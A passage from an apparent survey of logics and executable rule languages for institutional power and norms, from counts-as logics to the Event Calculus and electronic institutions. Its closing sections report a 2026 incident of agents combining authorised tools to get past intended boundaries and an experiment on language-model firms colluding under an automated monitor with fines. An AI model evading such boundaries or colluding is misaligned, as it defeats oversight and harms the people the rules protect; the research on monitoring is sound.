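The logics discussed so far mostly relate facts to facts. *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, relates acts to acts. It contrasts what Alvin Goldman calls causal generation, as when Jack kills Joe by shooting him, with conventional generation, which depends on a rule, as when a chess player wins by checkmating her opponent.

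In their logic, every basic fact is either physical or institutional, and to act is to make a basic fact true or false. An agent can directly change only physical facts. The relation "causes" connects physical acts to their physical effects, and the relation "counts as" connects an act to an institutional act, given a role. When an agent acts, the model updates the physical facts through "causes", then determines which roles the agent holds and updates the institutional facts through the rules for those roles.

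They illustrate this with two farmers who pump water from basins near a town. Pumping from basin 1 also lowers basin 2, which is a causal effect. When a policeman puts up a prohibition sign at a basin, this counts as withdrawing everybody's permission to pump there. If a farmer puts up the same sign, nobody's permission changes, because he does not hold the role of policeman. The farmers can still physically pump after the policeman puts up the sign, because this logic treats ability as a physical fact and permission as an institutional one.

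This treatment of roles removes the gap that elected offices left in the 1996 logic, because holding a role is an institutional fact and the update uses that fact directly.

In this logic, however, Herzig and colleagues say that an agent has the institutional power to achieve F with a set of acts if F already holds, or if the agent is able to perform one of the acts and F holds afterwards. By this definition, a treasurer who has lost her password has no power to make a payment, although she still holds the office and the rule is still in force. An ordinary member gains the power to have the miller paid as soon as the treasurer has paid him. The operator describes what an agent can achieve given the rules, so institutional power in this report's sense is better read from the role and the counts-as rule.

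Institutional acts do not chain automatically either. An update applies a counts-as rule only if the rule's left side is the agent's physical act or something that act causes. If a queen's move counts as checkmate and checkmate counts as winning, the move produces a checkmate but no win, unless somebody adds a rule that the move itself counts as winning. Herzig and colleagues deliberately leave open whether counts-as is transitive, because researchers disagree about it. They also acknowledge that their counts-as rules are fixed, so members of an institution cannot enact or repeal them.

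In *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, Sileno and colleagues argue that no single conditional can express every counts-as rule. "Bicycles count as vehicles" relates two states, and the second lasts as long as the first. "Raising a hand counts as making a bid" relates two events, and the bid remains after the hand has gone down. A conditional between states cannot express this, because it doesn't specify what happens once its "if" part stops being true. Sileno and colleagues therefore use Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places when a transition fires, and add logical rules for the static cases. Raising a hand fires a transition that puts a token in the place representing the bid, and the token stays there until another transition removes it.

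This objection does not apply to Herzig and colleagues, whose counts-as rules connect events. In their logic, a bid also stands after the bidder lowers their hand. But they restrict counts-as to actions, so they cannot express that bicycles count as vehicles. Each approach with only one kind of rule leaves out one of the two examples, which supports Sileno and colleagues' diagnosis.

Sileno and colleagues also deny that the link is causal. They argue that causes and effects belong to the same level of reality, while a raised hand and a bid do not. They propose supervenience instead. One domain supervenes on another if it cannot change without some change in the other, as many philosophers think that a person's mind cannot change without a change in the brain. This is useful for checking software, because if a model of an institution changes while the matching model of people's behaviour does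 not, one of the two is wrong. But supervenience only requires that some change occurs and does not specify which act produces which result, so a designer still needs the rules. Sileno and colleagues themselves raise the difficulty that a parliament can amend the rules that connect acts to institutional facts, while nobody can amend the laws that connect brains to minds.

### What each logic allows and what it costs

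The table lists the inferences that distinguish the logics. The first five rows follow Grossi and Jones. The third row covers a conditional that Gelati, Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor proposed before the rule-based system with r1 and r2. The last row follows from Boella and van der Torre's rules, before any ranking of exceptions.

| Conditional | A counts as A | If A counts as B, so does "A and C" | If A counts as B and B as C, A counts as C | If A counts as B, and "A and B" as C, A counts as C | If A counts as B, it counts as "B or D" |
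|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Sergot, 1996 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Grossi and colleagues, classification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gelati and colleagues, defeasible | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grossi and colleagues, proper classification | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lorini and colleagues, acceptance | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Boella and van der Torre, input/output | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

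Some of these differences matter less than they appear to. Proper classification loses the third inference only when the conclusion is true everywhere. For example, if A counts as B and B counts as A, the chain would end in "A counts as A". This will rarely affect a drafter who uses intermediate terms such as "owner" to shorten a code. Similarly, the 1996 logic does not allow the fourth inference as a way of deriving rules, but if A happens, C still holds as far as the institution is concerned. In that logic, one can therefore conclude that a payment was made, but not that the agent had the power to make it.

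The second column matters more, because a logic with a "yes" there gives powers to people like the badgering member. Input/output logic can withdraw a strengthened rule when it conflicts with a stronger one, but the badgering member's case involves no conflict. The defeasible conditional has a "no" for a different reason, namely that a further fact might be an exception. None of the five alternatives to the 1996 conditional has a built-in action operator, and Grossi and Jones list the connection between counts-as and action among the problems that logicians had not yet treated systematically.

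The logics also differ in how much computation they require. Checking whether a formula of Herzig and colleagues' logic can be true is NP-complete, as in ordinary propositional logic. It becomes PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe to be harder, once the language can express a choice between actions. Governatori and Rotolo can compute everything that follows from a theory in time proportional to its size, but they leave out the operator D_s because they consider it relevant mainly for comparing institutions. Each theory therefore describes a single institution, and a modeller who wants both the bank's and the cooperative's verdict on the thief's order has to run two theories and compare the results herself.

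## How are powers written as rules that a computer can execute?

The logics of counts-as show which conclusions follow from a rule, but the people who run an online market also need to know, at any moment, whose bids count, what the current price is, and who owes what to whom. Alexander Artikis, Marek Sergot and Jeremy Pitt, working at Imperial College London, addressed this by writing an institution's rules as a program that takes a record of events and computes each agent's current powers, permissions and obligations.

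### Open societies

Artikis, Sergot and Pitt (2009), in *Specifying norm-governed computational societies*, call a multi-agent system open if outsiders cannot see its members' internal workings, the members do not necessarily share a goal, and nobody can predict their behavior. An online market is open in this sense because each trader brings her own software. Artikis and Pitt (2008), in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, point out that when different parties build agents for conflicting purposes, some will break the rules by choice and others will simply fail to follow them.

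The cooperative would become open if it held its votes online and each of the seven members could send a software agent to vote for her. The rules of such a vote can depend only on what everyone can observe. They could require a member to send her vote before the chair closes the ballot, but not to have thought about the motion, since nobody can look inside the agent to check. The rules should also be public, because a member who programs an agent needs to know in advance what effects its messages will have. And they should be executable, so that two members who disagree about whether a vote came too late can run the same program on the same record and get the same answer.

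The 2009 framework describes a society on four levels: what each agent can physically do, which institutional powers it has, what it is permitted or obliged to do, and what sanctions it faces for breaking a rule. The designer decides how power and permission relate. In some societies an agent may do exactly what it has the power to do, while in others the rules forbid some acts that would still take effect. Artikis and colleagues call an act valid if the agent had the power to perform it at the time. They use ordinary verbs for attempts, so "x made a bid" means only that x signalled a bid, and the price changes only if the bid was valid.

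### The Event Calculus

The framework needs a language in which powers can come and go. One of the two that Artikis and colleagues use is the Event Calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986 as a way to work out what is true at a given time from a list of events. A fact that can change over time is a fluent. Whether a ballot is open is a fluent, and so is whether a member has the power to vote. The main predicates are:

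- happens(A, T): event A occurs at time T.
- initially(F): fluent F holds at time 0.
- initiates(A, F, T): if A occurs at T, then F starts to hold.
- terminates(A, F, T): if A occurs at T, then F stops holding.
- holdsAt(F, T): F holds at time T.

The record of a meeting supplies the "happens" facts, and the designer of the institution writes the rules about what each event initiates or terminates. The computer answers questions about what holds at a time by combining these with a few general rules, which are the same for every institution:

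```
holdsAt(F, T) ← initially(F), not broken(F, 0, T)

holdsAt(F, T) ← happens(A, S), S < T,
                initiates(A, F, S), not broken(F, S, T)

broken(F, S, T) ← happens(B, U), S ≤ U, U < T,
                  terminates(B, F, U)
```

The arrow means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for anything of the right kind. Under the second rule, F holds at time T if an event at an earlier time S initiated it and no event has ended it since. "Not" means the computer finds no proof of the statement that follows, which programmers call negation by failure.

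A fluent persists until something ends it. Without this principle, known as inertia, a designer would have to write that the ballot stays open when a member votes, that it stays open when a member leaves the room, and so on for every event and fluent.

Some fluents have values other than true and false. For example, a motion's status may be open or closed. Another general rule ensures that when an event gives a fluent a new value, it also ends the old one.

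Because of the inequalities in the rules, a fluent does not yet hold at the moment an event initiates it, but it still holds at the moment an event terminates it. If the chair opens a ballot at time 1 and closes it at time 5, the ballot is open at times 2, 3, 4 and 5.

### Rules for a vote

Suppose the members of the cooperative, m1 to m7, have made m1 their chair and vote by sending messages. The miller, who sells them flour but is not a member, can write to the same address. Anybody can send any message at any time, so the level of physical ability needs no rules. The rules for the powers are:

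```
holdsAt(pow(open(X, M)), T) ←
    chair(X), holdsAt(status(M) = idle, T)

holdsAt(pow(vote(X, M, V)), T) ←
    member(X), holdsAt(status(M) = open, T),
    not holdsAt(recorded(X, M) = W, T)

holdsAt(pow(close(X, M)), T) ←
    chair(X), holdsAt(status(M) = open, T)

holdsAt(pow(declare(X, M, R)), T) ←
    chair(X), holdsAt(status(M) = closed, T)
```

Each act names the agent who performs it, so vote(m2, f, aye) is m2's message in favour of motion f. The chair has the power to open a ballot on an idle motion, meaning one that nobody has yet put to a vote. A member has the power to vote while the ballot is open, provided she has no recorded vote on the motion. Once the chair has closed the ballot, she has the power to declare a result R, which is either "carried" or "lost".

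The next four rules give the acts their effects:

```
initiates(open(X, M), status(M) = open, T) ←
    holdsAt(pow(open(X, M)), T)

initiates(vote(X, M, V), recorded(X, M) = V, T) ←
    holdsAt(pow(vote(X, M, V)), T)

initiates(close(X, M), status(M) = closed, T) ←
    holdsAt(pow(close(X, M)), T)

initiates(declare(X, M, R), status(M) = R, T) ←
    holdsAt(pow(declare(X, M, R)), T)
```

Here the condition about power replaces the counts-as arrow. A message that reads "I vote aye" counts as a vote if its sender has the power to vote at that time, and otherwise it changes nothing.

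Exceptions and elected roles, which were awkward in Jones and Sergot's 1996 logic, become easy to write. To add an exception, the drafter adds a "not" condition to a power rule, for instance that nobody is threatening the chair. The rule then applies whenever the record contains no threat. If the members elect their chair, the drafter can make chair(X) a fluent that an election initiates, and the power rules can use it like any other fluent.

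Finally, the members forbid the chair to declare a false result:

```
holdsAt(forbidden(declare(X, M, R)), T) ←
    holdsAt(pow(declare(X, M, R)), T), not count(M, R, T)

initiates(declare(X, M, R), sanctioned(X), T) ←
    holdsAt(forbidden(declare(X, M, R)), T)
```

The count gives "carried" if there are more recorded ayes than noes, and "lost" otherwise, so a tied motion is lost. The rules permit everything they do not forbid, including the miller's messages.

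### The vote, step by step

Motion f is that the cooperative should buy all its flour from the miller for a year. Each row of the table shows the state of affairs in which an event occurs, so the event's effects first appear in the next row.

| Time | Event | Status of f | Recorded votes | Power to vote | Chair's other powers | Forbidden to the chair | Sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
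| 0 | None | Idle | None | Nobody | Open | Nothing | Nobody |
| 1 | m1 opens the ballot | Idle | None | Nobody | Open | Nothing | Nobody |
| 2 | m2 votes aye | Open | None | m1 to m7 | Close | Nothing | Nobody |
| 3 | The miller votes aye | Open | m2 aye | m1, m3 to m7 | Close | Nothing | Nobody |
| 4 | m3 votes no | Open | m2 aye | m1, m3 to m7 | Close | Nothing | Nobody |
| 5 | m1 closes the ballot | Open | m2 aye, m3 no | m1, m4 to m7 | Close | Nothing | Nobody |
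| 6 | m4 votes no | Closed | m2 aye, m3 no | Nobody | Declare carried, declare lost | Declare carried | Nobody |
| 7 | m1 declares f carried | Closed | m2 aye, m3 no | Nobody | Declare carried, declare lost | Declare carried | Nobody |
| 8 | None | Carried | m2 aye, m3 no | Nobody | None | Nothing | m1 |

The miller's ballot at time 3 has no effect because the power to vote requires membership and the computer finds no proof that the miller is a member. The fluents at time 4 are therefore the same as at time 3. m4's ballot at time 6 also fails, although m4 is a member, because the power to vote ended when the chair closed the ballot.

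The valid votes are tied, so the true result is that the motion f is lost, but the chair has the power to declare it carried. To find out whether f is carried at time 8, the computer works backwards. The declaration at time 7 made f carried if m1 had the power to make it, and she had that power if she was chair and the ballot was closed. The ballot was closed because m1 closed it at time 5, when it was open. It was open because she opened it at time 1, when the motion was still in its initial idle status. The computer finds no event since time 7 that ended the carried status, so f is carried at time 8.

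The same declaration triggers a sanction against m1. The ballot still counts as closed at time 7, so the prohibition is in force when she breaks it. If her declaration had changed the ballot's status immediately, it would have removed the prohibition before the sanction rule could apply.

She may have made an honest mistake. If she had counted every message that arrived before she closed the ballot, including the miller's, she would have found two ayes and one no. The rules treat a mistake and a deliberate fraud the same way because nobody else can observe her intent. A cooperative that cares about the difference would have to hold a hearing and write rules for that too.

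The members could also have made the count a condition of the chair's power, so that a false declaration would have no effect. They face the same choice with the treasurer's spending limit. Leaving the count out lets the miller rely on what the chair declares.

### Protocols that researchers have specified

Artikis and colleagues use the example of the contract-net protocol, a standard procedure for awarding work by tender. A cartographer invites three explorers to bid for the job of surveying a region for oil, awards it to one of them and pays for the result. In one run, explorer e1 bids at time 4, just after the deadline at time 3, and the bid has no effect on anybody's powers. Explorer e2 wins the contract in the second round but fails to report the result in time. The program derives the obligation to report at time 10 and the sanction at time 11. It only records the sanction and attaches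 no penalty to it.

In this example an agent has permission to perform an act exactly when it has the power to perform it. The chair's false declaration could not occur under such rules, because every valid act would also be permitted. Artikis and colleagues kept power and permission apart in an earlier specification of an argumentation protocol. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) uses a protocol based on it. One agent, the proponent, claims a thesis, another questions it, and a third, the determiner, declares the winner when the time is up. If both sides have accepted the thesis by then, the determiner may declare only the proponent the winner.

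Researchers have also specified committee votes and NetBill, a protocol for selling encrypted digital goods. The voting procedure in *Stream Reasoning with Cycles* (Mantenoglou, Pitsikalis and Artikis, 2022) has more steps than the cooperative's, since somebody has to propose a motion and somebody else has to second it before voting can start. The smart-contract language Symboleo uses the Event Calculus to track the parties' obligations and powers as a contract proceeds. Other researchers write such rules in answer-set programming, a related kind of logic programming, or build them into the middleware that carries agents' messages.

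### Searching all possible runs with C+

A record of events can show that a chair broke a rule. Before adopting the rules, members might want to know whether any sequence of events could leave the chair with the power to do something forbidden. For this kind of question, Artikis and colleagues use C+, a language that Enrico Giunchiglia and colleagues developed for describing actions and their effects.

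A specification in C+ defines a labelled transition system, a graph of all the states an institution can be in, with an arrow for each act that leads from one state to another. A tool called the Causal Calculator translates the specification into propositional logic and uses a satisfiability solver, which searches for a way to make a set of formulas true together. The tool can predict the state that follows from a sequence of acts, find a sequence that leads to a given state, or fill in missing information about an earlier state.

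The Causal Calculator searched the contract net for a state in which some agent had the power but not the permission to perform an act. With n explorers and at most r rounds of bidding, the longest possible run has 2nr + r + n + 5 steps, which is 22 for three explorers and two rounds. The search found no such state within 22 steps, so none exists in that case.

For the cooperative's rules, the same question has an answer after two steps. The chair opens a ballot and closes it before anybody can vote. The ayes do not outnumber the noes, so the true result is "lost", but she has the power to declare the motion carried. After seeing this, the members might want to add a minimum voting period.

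Searching every run takes a lot of computation. The Causal Calculator generates a complete description of every state, even when the question concerns a single power, and it has to recompile parts of the specification whenever agents join or leave. Artikis and colleagues concluded that it was too slow for use while a society is running. Their Event Calculus program, the Society Visualiser, was fast enough for this and handled additional participants and rounds better. They make this comparison in words and refer readers to Artikis's 2003 thesis for the timings. The Society Visualiser only makes predictions from a record, so the two tools suit different stages of the work.

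C+ also has no direct way to represent a deadline such as "by Friday at the latest". The effects of an act depend only on the current state, so each state has to contain any history that still matters, such as all the valid bids so far.

The C+ version of the contract net leaves out invalid acts, so a late bid never appears in a run. Sergot (2004), in *(C+)++*, extends the language to represent failed attempts and adds a conditional "counts as" relation between acts. "X signals α" means that X attempts the act α, and "X : α" means that X performs it successfully. An agent X has the power to do α when X's signalling α counts as X's doing it. In Sergot's example, a ten-year-old called Jeremy tries to offer his father's car for sale. His attempt does not count as an offer because he has no power to make one. His father can still forbid the attempt.

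The extension also separates prohibitions on acts from prohibitions on results. Sergot imagines a republic in which the birth of a child counts as its acquiring citizenship if either parent is a citizen. If the republic forbids couples to have a second child, it doesn't follow that the child is forbidden to become a citizen, since the child might be naturalised. But if the republic forbids the children of Adam and Eve to be citizens, it follows that Adam and Eve may not have a child while either is a citizen, because the birth would make the child a citizen. A drafter who prohibits an institutional result may therefore prohibit many physical acts without intending to. In the cooperative, a ban on being in debt to the miller could make it wrong for the treasurer to sign an order for flour, if her signature counts as incurring the debt.

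This extension is closer to Jones and Sergot's conditional than the other executable languages are, and Sergot describes it as essentially the same idea in a different setting. It did not yet represent roles or several institutions at once.

### Keeping up with a stream of events

Working backwards through the record is fast enough for a committee of seven, but a busy market may produce messages faster than a program can answer questions this way. The 2015 version of *Reactive Reasoning with the Event Calculus* introduces a faster dialect called RTEC, for "Event Calculus for Run-Time reasoning".

 

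RTEC computes and stores the intervals during which each fluent holds, so later queries only need to look them up. It finds each time at which an event initiates the fluent and pairs it with the next time at which an event ends it. For motion f, it would store that the ballot was open from time 2 to time 5. RTEC can also combine intervals. In the argumentation protocol of Kouvaras and colleagues, a concession is objectionable when it is proper but not timely, so RTEC subtracts the intervals in which it is timely from those in which it is proper.

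At each query, RTEC processes only the events within a recent window and discards older ones, so the amount of computation depends on the length of the window rather than the whole history. If messages tend to arrive late, the operator can make the window longer than the time between queries, so that RTEC still processes messages that arrived too late for the previous query.

Storing results works only if the engine computes the fluents in a suitable order, which is difficult when they depend on each other in a circle. In the cooperative's rules, a recorded vote depends on the power to vote, which in turn depends on there being no recorded vote. This circle is harmless, because a vote depends on the record at the time it arrives and changes the record only for later times, but the original RTEC could not process such rules. Mantenoglou and colleagues extended it to do so by storing intermediate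 results as it goes around the circle. They illustrate the benefit of storing these results with a thirty-line derivation that establishes when somebody has validly proposed a motion. If another member proposes the same motion, a simple Event Calculus program repeats 27 of those lines to establish that the second proposal has no effect.

In *Reactive Reasoning with the Event Calculus*, RTEC met the performance requirements that a survey of event-processing use cases had estimated for most applications of the time. Tsilionis, Artikis and Paliouras (2022), in *Incremental Event Calculus for Run-Time Reasoning*, found that an incremental version was even faster in many practical cases. *Stream Reasoning with Deadlines* (2022) adds effects that expire, such as a proposal that lapses unless somebody seconds it in time. The engine's developers made these speed comparisons, but the results make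 it plausible that computing powers while a large system runs is no longer the main obstacle.

### Where the rules and the events come from

People still have to write the rules, and few of those who understand a cooperative's customs can also write logic programs. Kouvaras and colleagues try to solve this problem with genRTEC, which uses large language models to translate short plain-language descriptions into RTEC rules. They compared the generated rules with hand-written ones for e-commerce, voting and argumentation protocols and in four other domains. They report that the generated rules predict the correct results with high accuracy and run about as efficiently as the hand-written ones.

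This test requires a hand-written version known to be right, which a cooperative starting from its rule book does not have. The rule book may also be ambiguous, as it was about the treasurer's limit. For example, "the chair may not declare a false result" could be a prohibition or a limit on her power. Programs based on these two readings give the same answers until a chair declares a false result, so someone who knows what the members meant would have to read the generated rules and choose.

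The program also depends on accurate reports of events. If the message from m3 is lost, the program counts one aye and no noes, derives that the motion is truly carried, and imposes no sanction on the chair. Under negation by failure, it treats an unreported event as one that did not happen. Whoever controls the record can therefore change the result without having any of the powers in the rules, much as the thief could move money with the treasurer's password.

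Some versions of the Event Calculus handle doubtful reports by giving each fluent a probability. *The Complex Event Recognition Group* (2018) explains that the probability rises each time the conditions for starting the fluent are met and falls when the conditions for ending it are met. This suits reports from a camera that may have misread a scene. It is less suitable for a ballot, because members need to know whether the motion passed. The treasurer could not decide whether to order the flour knowing only that the motion was seventy per cent likely to have passed.

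Artikis and colleagues assume a single institution whose rules stay fixed while it runs, though later systems let agents change the rules. Even with fixed rules, the program has to take some facts as given, such as chair(m1). A copy with chair(miller) instead would derive the miller's powers just as correctly. The program is therefore no better than the 1996 logic at ranking the members' institution above one that an outsider declares for himself. The members could add a rule that only an election makes somebody chair, but the miller could then add an election to his record.

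## How do electronic institutions enforce roles and rules?

An Event Calculus program can work out from a record of messages who holds which powers, but it does not control which messages reach the other agents. An electronic institution adds software that receives every message and can pass it on, discard it or charge the sender for it.

### A fish auction, scene by scene

Suppose a harbour sells its catch online, and restaurants send software agents to buy. For each lot, the auctioneer calls out falling prices, and the first buyer to answer "mine" gets the fish at the last price called.

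García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, describe the parts of such an institution. Roles are labels such as "buyer" and "auctioneer". Every message contains a verb such as "ask" or "inform", the sender and receiver with their roles, the content, and the time. A scene is a protocol for one purpose, drawn as a graph whose arrows are labelled with the messages that lead from one state to the next. Scenes are linked by transitions, where agents synchronise before moving on.

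The harbour might have three scenes, for admission, bidding and payment. A restaurant's agent connects to a governor, a program that belongs to the institution and handles only this agent. In the admission scene, the agent asks to join as a buyer and deposits 300 euros. Once an official accepts, the governor takes the agent through the transition to the bidding scene. While the auctioneer is calling prices, the protocol lets buyers send only one message, "mine". If the agent sends it at 240 euros and the governor passes it on, the scene moves to a state in which the lot is sold. The agent then goes to the payment scene and can leave once it has paid.

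García-Camino and colleagues generate the governors from the specification, so a governor follows the protocol by construction. The restaurant's agent makes the choices the protocol leaves open, such as when to bid.

Designers can draw an institution's roles, scenes and messages in ISLANDER, a graphical editor. Middleware called AMELI then runs the institution by mediating the agents' messages and applying sanctions. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues describe a toolkit called EIDE that combines the two (*Institutional AI*, 2026). Nicoletta Fornara and Tina Balke-Visser report that engineers have used this approach to run the Spanish Fish Market and to build a hotel information system and a support tool for markets in water rights (*Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Journal of Applied Logics, 2018).

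### Blocking a message or penalising it

In the same special issue, Alechina, Dastani and Logan contrast two ways designers can uphold a rule. Regimentation makes a breach impossible, for instance by having the software ignore the offending action or undo its effects. Under enforcement, agents can breach the rule, and the system responds, usually with a sanction.

Suppose the harbour forbids buyers to spend more than their deposit, and an agent with a deposit of 300 euros wants to say "mine" at 340. In García-Camino and colleagues' system, a message starts as an attempt and becomes an official utterance only if a rule confirms it. The harbour could therefore be designed in at least three ways.

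| Design | Can the agent send "mine"? | Does it buy the fish? | What does the breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governor removes the option | No | No | Nothing |
| A rule deletes the attempt and fines the agent | Yes | No | A tenth of its credit |
| A rule confirms the attempt and fines the agent | Yes | Yes | The price and a fine |

García-Camino and colleagues describe the first two. They call the first "draconian" because the agent can never attempt anything forbidden. The 10 per cent fine in the second is their example. The third needs only a small change to the rule.

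Under the first two designs the agent has no institutional power to buy above its deposit, even though the harbour worded its rule as a prohibition. Under the third it has the power but not the permission, like the cooperative's treasurer when she signs for 1,400 euros. Regimentation therefore limits what an agent can do in the market to what the rules recognise, while enforcement lets it act without permission but penalises it for doing so.

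Like access-control software, the system has no separate term for power. Under its basic rule, an attempt takes effect if the sender has permission. To implement the third design, a designer has to write an exception for attempts that are forbidden but still valid.

Regimentation is limited because a governor can block a message but cannot make an agent pay. Fornara and Balke-Visser cite the obligation to pay for a product on receipt as one that designers should enforce with sanctions. The harbour can keep a buyer agent in the payment scene, but the agent's owner can switch it off. But enforcement works only when someone detects the breach. A restaurant and a fisherman who make a private deal on the quay escape both methods. So does a thief with the restaurant's login, because the governor escorts whoever connects as the restaurant.

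Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, analyse how ability and power can stop matching when goods lie outside the software. In their example, loosely based on a dispute over a Lego collection, an owner leaves goods with a broker to sell. The broker goes bankrupt and loses his power to sell, but the goods are still in his shop and he can still hand them to a customer. Marino and colleagues call this an "illegitimate ability", meaning an ability not covered by any of the agent's powers. The opposite mismatch occurs after a normal sale, when the broker still has the power to sell but no goods left to sell. Marino and colleagues model the physical steps as a Petri net, pair each state of the net with the list of current powers and duties, and look for mismatches in every state the process can reach. A designer can then decide, for example,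 that bankruptcy should also trigger the return of the goods.

### InstAL and explicit powers

In the InstAL language, the designer writes counts-as rules directly, as rules by which one event generates another. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes a program that takes a trace of observable events, translates the rules for an answer-set solver, and returns the sequence of institutional states. Facts persist until an event ends them, as in the Event Calculus.

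The harbour's rules might look like this, leaving out the declarations and the permissions for routine events:

```
join(B)      generates  admit(B);
shout(B, L)  generates  buy(B, L) if onSale(L);

admit(B)     initiates  pow(buy(B, L)), perm(buy(B, L));
buy(B, L)    initiates  owns(B, L), obl(pay(B, L), noon, default(B));
buy(B, L)    terminates onSale(L);
default(B)   terminates perm(buy(B, L));

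initially    onSale(L), pow(admit(B));
```

Here "join", "shout", "pay" and "noon" are events that the software can observe, while "admit" and "buy" exist only in the institution. A generated event occurs only if the institution has empowered it, which "pow" records. If an event occurs without "perm", the program records a violation. The obligation requires buyer B to pay for lot L before the next noon, and otherwise the event "default" occurs.

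Suppose a stranger shouts for lot 1 before joining. The lot is on sale, so the second rule applies, but nobody has given the stranger the power to buy, and no purchase occurs. The restaurant's agent joins, shouts for lot 1 and owns it. It fails to pay by noon, so it defaults and loses its permission to buy. If it then shouts for lot 2, it still has the power to buy, so it owns that lot too, and the program records a violation. If the harbour writes "pow" in place of "perm" in the default rule, the agent does not get lot 2. The rule "defaulters may not buy" could mean either version, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the treasurer's limit.

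Marina De Vos, Julian Padget and Owen Cliffe extended this approach to several institutions, so that one institution can have the power to change the state of another. A modeller could then state whether the bank's acceptance of an order changes the cooperative's books.

### Organisational models and eFLINT

Some designers start from an organisation's goals and structure instead of its messages. Fornara and Balke-Visser report that Davide Grossi distinguishes the institutional view of a role, as a set of norms, from the organisational view, as a position in a structure.

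MOISE+ specifies a hierarchy of roles, a breakdown of goals, and the norms that bind roles to goals. OperA uses three separate models: an organisational model of roles, interactions and norms, a social model in which agents take on roles through contracts, and an interaction model of what the agents then do. Both MOISE+ and OperA can express that the treasurer must pay suppliers by Friday. They attach norms to roles but have no separate predicate for power, so another part of the system must define the effect of her signature. Marino and colleagues make a similar criticism of NPL, a norm programming language still under active development, which they describe as centred on obligations.

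OCeAN, a model from Fornara's group, attaches both norms and powers to roles, and an agent exercises a power by making a public declaration. eFLINT, a norm language used by the Amsterdam group behind Marino and colleagues' paper, also represents power explicitly. Its "sync" command ties an event in the world to an institutional one, much as "generates" does in InstAL. But Marino and colleagues object that both languages leave the relation between duties and the powers needed to discharge them implicit. Neither automatically warns a designer who obliges an agent to sell without giving that agent the power to do so.

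### Which guarantees survive a change of agent?

In 2026 researchers began to apply these designs to agents that run on language models. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) presents seven historical institutions, including the Qin-Han and Tang administrations and the US federal government, as specifications that such agents carry out. The software and models are the same for every institution, so only the rules vary. The outcome measure is the number of tasks the agents complete, which reflects efficiency more than power.

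Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested whether an institution's guarantees hold when its agents change. They built a simulated settlement in which inhabitants draw water and haul ore. A ledger checks each attempted act against the state of the simulated world, and either accepts it into a single history or refuses it with a reason. They then disabled parts of the inhabitants' reasoning, killed and restarted the inhabitants mid-task, replaced them with a language model (DeepSeek V4 Flash), and fed them false reports. The five guarantees they had fixed in advance held in every run.

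| Guarantee | What the agents did | Did they put it under strain? |
|---|---|---|
| There is one accepted history | Held conflicting beliefs and acted on false ones | Yes |
| The ledger refuses every invalid act with a reason | Made 5,455 attempts based on one false report | Yes |
| Duties can be recovered from the record | Restarted without any memory | Yes |
| The ledger never accepts the same work twice | Resumed tasks after restarting | Yes |
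| The ledger never accepts a false claim of completion | Made 2,581 claims, all of them true | No |

Marsden and colleagues draw the distinction in the last column themselves. The language model never falsely claimed completion, so there were no such claims for the check to detect.

The agents' behaviour changed a great deal. Inhabitants that trusted the source of the false report together made roughly nine hundred futile attempts per run, while those that distrusted it made none. When several agents needed the same resource, the original inhabitants retried about forty times per run, and the language model gave up after one to three refusals.

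The researchers answer the objection that they merely confirmed what they had programmed by pointing out that engineers also design databases to stay consistent and still test them under load. This justifies testing under load, but, as the researchers acknowledge, no agent in the experiment had an incentive to look for a way round the ledger. Agents outside the laboratory may look for one. Marino and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face platform as a reminder that agents can combine authorised tools to get past the boundaries their designers intended.

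The ledger also accepts or rejects acts based on the state of the world, not on who the actor is. It blocks anyone from hauling ore that does not exist, but apart from reservations of contested resources, it makes little distinction between a treasurer and an ordinary member. The experiment is therefore good evidence for regimentation but weaker evidence about institutional power.

An institution can keep a reliable record and still make wrong judgements. In a separate set of runs, a tribunal in the settlement investigated sabotaged mine supports and blamed innocent inhabitants or causes in 44 of 107 cases. The researchers then changed one rule so that the evidence kept the earlier reading alongside the new one, and a sudden change could prompt a closer look. The number of such cases fell to 4.

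### A market with fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested enforcement in *Institutional AI*, the experimental companion to the paper of the same name. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell two products. The models receive past prices, quantities and profits and keep notes from round to round, but they cannot message each other.

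The experiment builds on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms can earn more by colluding. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. Firm 1 makes product A at 40 a unit and B at 50, and firm 2 has the reverse costs. In the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where each firm responds as well as it can to the other's output, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, it earns 1,800. Dividing the market this way raises each firm's profit by about 356 per round and the price from 63 to 70.

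Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes:

- Ungoverned: the prompt tells each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit.
- Constitutional: the prompt adds a fixed notice that prohibits collusion, market division and restricting output.
- Institutional: a public file, the manifest, lists the possible statuses of a firm and the moves between them, from active to warning, fined and suspended, with ways back for firms that improve.

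In the institutional regime, a program called the Oracle applies fixed thresholds to four signals: firms changing output in step, firms' quantities staying close together, high concentration, and high specialisation. A second program, the Controller, can change a firm's status only in ways that the manifest declares. Fines are 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars. Each round, every firm sees its own status, the other firm's status, and advice on how to recover. This is enforcement because the software doesn't alter the quantities firms choose, except during suspension, when it forces production to zero.

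The design rests on the condition pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that evidence of collusion triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the gain from colluding. Using Lin and colleagues' numbers, a 35 per cent fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so a firm gains nothing by dividing the market if it expects to be fined in more than about 56 per cent of rounds. At the top fine rate, expecting a fine in 20 per cent of rounds is enough to remove the gain.

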